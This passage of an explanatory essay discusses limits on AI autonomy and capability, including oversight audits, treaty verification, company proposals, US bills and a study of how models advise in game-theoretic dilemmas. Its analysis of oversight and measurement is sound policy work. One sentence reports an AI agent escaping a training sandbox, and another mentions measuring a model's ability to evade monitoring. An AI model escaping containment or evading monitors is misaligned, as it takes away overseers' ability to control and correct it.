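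Limits on autonomy are also harder to verify than limits on computing power. *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement under which inspectors could count most of a country's chips. But they couldn't tell by looking at a data centre whether an officer had read the plan its AI was carrying out. They would also have more places to check, because developers train the most capable models at a few large sites, while people can loosen oversight in any office that uses AI. Inspectors would need to see logs, approval rules and perhaps the results of tests with planted errors, all of which an army has good reasons to keep secret.

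Small violations are the hardest to detect, and they benefit the violator. If actor 1 secretly goes to 0.4 while actor 2 keeps to 0.3, actor 1 gains about 2 points and actor 2 loses 8, as in the first of the ten rounds. Suppose that discovery would end the agreement, and both actors would then go to 1 for a single round. Actor 1 would lose 42 points in that round, so even a 5% chance of discovery should deter it. But actor 2 would also lose 42 points, so it might overlook the violation.

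Imprecise inspections can still be useful. If inspectors reliably detect any violation that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1, negotiators who would accept 0.3 can set the treaty limit at 0.2. This stops working if the inspectors get used to readings of 0.3 and start to worry only about 0.4.

### How a limit creates a trigger

A fixed limit on AI autonomy shows when oversight has become too loose, even if all the rivals loosen it together, which a comparison between them would miss. If the rivals have agreed to the limit, they also have the right to object when one of them exceeds it. Once every shop on a street has agreed to close by seven, for example, an owner can object to a neighbor who is still open at ten past without staying open late too.

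The limit has to be low enough that people can still act when someone crosses it. All the actors might also cross it in the same month, leaving nobody in a position to accuse the others. The American trading halts avoid this problem because they take effect automatically, and a treaty could likewise specify in advance what happens at each level.

A limit on autonomy also needs a unit that actors can measure. A scale from 0 to 1 is convenient in a model, but no ministry could look up its own level of autonomy on it.

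### What RAND would measure

Moon and Boudreaux offer a possible unit in their model of decisive coalitions. One of their four proposals for using it is to develop "agency evaluations". Evaluators already test whether a new AI model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but not what happens to people's decisions when an organisation adopts it. Moon and Boudreaux want benchmarks that detect when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences the result, or shapes which options people see. Boudreaux told RAND that the researchers are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could run on each new model.

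Such an audit would have to examine the organisation as well as the model. People at a ministry would still be in charge if the AI found twelve workable budgets and presented only three, as long as they always asked for the other nine.

They also propose requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on what makes decisions legitimate and reversible in each area. The board with three AI members and two people shows what different minimums would achieve.

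| What a decision requires | Minimal coalitions | What the two people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any three votes | 9 mixed, 1 of AI only | Nothing without an AI vote |
| Three votes, at least one from a person | 9 mixed | Block a proposal if both refuse |
| Three votes, including both people | 3 mixed | Block a proposal if either refuses |

With a minimum in place, the AI members can no longer decide alone. But none of these rules lets the two people pass anything without an AI vote, so even if they block a bad budget, they can't adopt a better one on their own. They would need a third seat to do that. They would also need to use their votes, and a rule about who must approve a decision doesn't ensure that they read it first.

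The third proposal is to track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change will look catastrophic. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The time figures could show that review is rushed, since an official who approves 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a fall from 10% to 2% could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped paying attention. Planting errors in the recommendations would help to distinguish the two. If officials still catch nine out of ten planted errors, the AI has probably improved.

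Finally, Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, organisations would have to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberation. If a ministry worked without AI for five of its 250 working days each year and got half as much done on those days, the test would reduce its annual output by 1%. Rivals who tested equally often would lose a similar share, although armies would want to hide the dates of their tests from rivals because they would be weaker on those days.

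An agreement could base its limit on this test, letting an organisation hand a task to AI as long as its own staff could still take the task back within, say, a month. Inspectors would then watch an exercise instead of judging how carefully people read the AI's work all year. This limit would protect people's ability to reverse decisions better than their everyday influence over them, but symmetric drift makes the ability to reverse decisions the hardest to recover.

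### Limits on capability

AI companies have been debating a different kind of limit, on how capable AI may become. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits and stay below each one until they reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

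In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also credited commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Since they proposed limits as well, they evidently don't think competition is enough to keep people in control.

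Their reasoning applies even if alignment succeeds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The owners of Christiano's aligned firm keep control by deciding how its profits are used, but if they can't understand what the firm does, they may not know what they are choosing between.

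The measure they suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives a probability of 1/4 to each word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. A lower loss means better predictions.

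Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that loosens only after a developer passes a demanding test would still be a limit. But Downes has a point if there is no test and no one to run it.

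OpenAI and Anthropic have each recently held back on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". On the day they published their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; Faisal). One actor can therefore show restraint despite competition, but each delay can reduce its power share, and few actors would accept that repeatedly.

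Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, together with scores on a general index of capability.

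| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to oaoage, he would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. Pachocki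 had also acknowledged that comparing companies is difficult.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies devote to improving AI. Companies would then be tempted to relabel this work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to solve this problem. They exempt some safety and product work, because the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would leave no exempt computing power for safety research. They count doubtful cases as capabilities work because wrongly exempting capabilities work would do more harm than counting other work by mistake.

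### Whether such limits would preserve oversight

A limit on capability would not stop people from handing more decisions to the AI they already have. Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. The ministers in the twenty-year story could have gone through every stage with a single model good enough to write a budget.

Capability still affects how hard it is to keep people attentive. In the insurance example, careful checking cost the company $10 per file when the AI made a mistake in one file out of ten, and $1,000 per file when it made a mistake in one out of a thousand. A limit that kept AI at the less capable level would keep checking affordable. It would also hold down the speed advantage of skipping review, which grows as AI gets faster. A capability limit is therefore probably best at slowing the growth of pressure to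 loosen oversight, and it works better if it comes early.

OpenAI's version is more directly connected to oversight, because passing the first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. But automated monitoring might satisfy that condition while people approve less and less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring autonomy itself. It proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, so they can verify these figures. If its competitors did the same, each company would have some evidence about the others' oversight, but they would still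 have to choose a number for any shared limit.

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026), who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wants a balance of power in which nobody dominates. But Ball warns that decentralisation doesn't solve everything and that people can lose power while they still vote. One of Ball's principles is that when AI takes high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' safety or property, it must be possible to trace them to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. This rule needs no numerical limit, and it would be easier to check than how carefully someone reviewed a decision. It might also encourage organisations to keep an employee involved mainly to take the blame.

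### Promises and bills

The United States and China have agreed, at least in words, on one limit to autonomy. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House.

The statement set up no inspections, didn't define human control, and didn't include the other nuclear powers. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that interpret radar signals, rank targets or prepare the options, so a president with six minutes to choose among three AI-written plans would arguably comply.

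The two leaders probably gave up little by promising not to let AI start a nuclear war, since neither had much to gain from allowing it. The promise is therefore weak evidence that their countries would accept limits on AI that flies drones or plans logistics, where looser oversight could give them a real advantage. But if either country announced that AI could now launch its nuclear missiles, the other could call this a broken commitment rather than one more step in a gradual loosening of oversight.

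A legislature can bind every company in its country on the same day, as a stock exchange does with its traders. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

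Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, AI could complete tasks about 32 times as long by the time those measures took effect. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which would make any limit harder to enforce.

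The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the two-actor model, an actor that bears more than five-sixths of the harm from its own autonomy has no reason to take the first step toward it. Liability could therefore sometimes replace a limit, but only for harms that a court can trace and price, and a court can do neither for people's gradual loss of influence.

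An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and even passing one may be hard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### What AI would advise

If ministers ask AI whether to accept a limit, the answer may depend on which AI they ask. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. They started with about 1,600 risks from an MIT repository and used GPT-5.1 to pick out those that involve several actors. GPT-5.1 then turned these risks into stories, each structured as one of six standard two-player games, and discarded the poor stories. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by game and agreed on 26.

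In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between accepting a strict, verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. If both accept the limit, they keep rough military parity. If only one accepts, the other gains a decisive edge, and if neither does, both are worse off than if both had accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

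Each AI model in the main test played both sides. Across all games, the models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, which resemble the two-actor model, they did so only 47% of the time, and the rate varied widely between AI models.

| Model | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
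| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% |

Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its score, so there is little reason to expect more capable models to favour restraint automatically.

A low score also doesn't mean the advice was bad for the person who asked. The test measures whether AI favours what is best for both sides, and a minister may not have asked for that. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example, a loyal adviser might reasonably recommend defecting.

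The models' choices also depend on how people describe the problem. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. When they removed the story and gave only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91% of the time. A ministry that gives a model only a table of a treaty's gains and losses may therefore receive more aggressive advice than one that also describes what an arms race could do to people.

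Rivals may also choose different AI advisers. When different models played each other, they did 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the drop. An actor that expects its rival to consult a ruthless AI therefore has a reason to avoid a cooperative one, so the original dilemma recurs in the choice of adviser.

Cobben and colleagues then changed the rules of the games for six of the models. The best joint outcome became 31 percentage points more common when a trusted mediator privately recommended a move to each side, but only 3 points more common when the sides could sign binding contracts. Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, where collisions rose from 6% to 38% as models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight. A promise of restraint can encourage the other side to take more risks. Mediation worked much better, but the researchers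 had told the models in their prompts to trust the mediator. Rival states would have to agree on a mediator they both trusted and share enough information for that person to give good advice.
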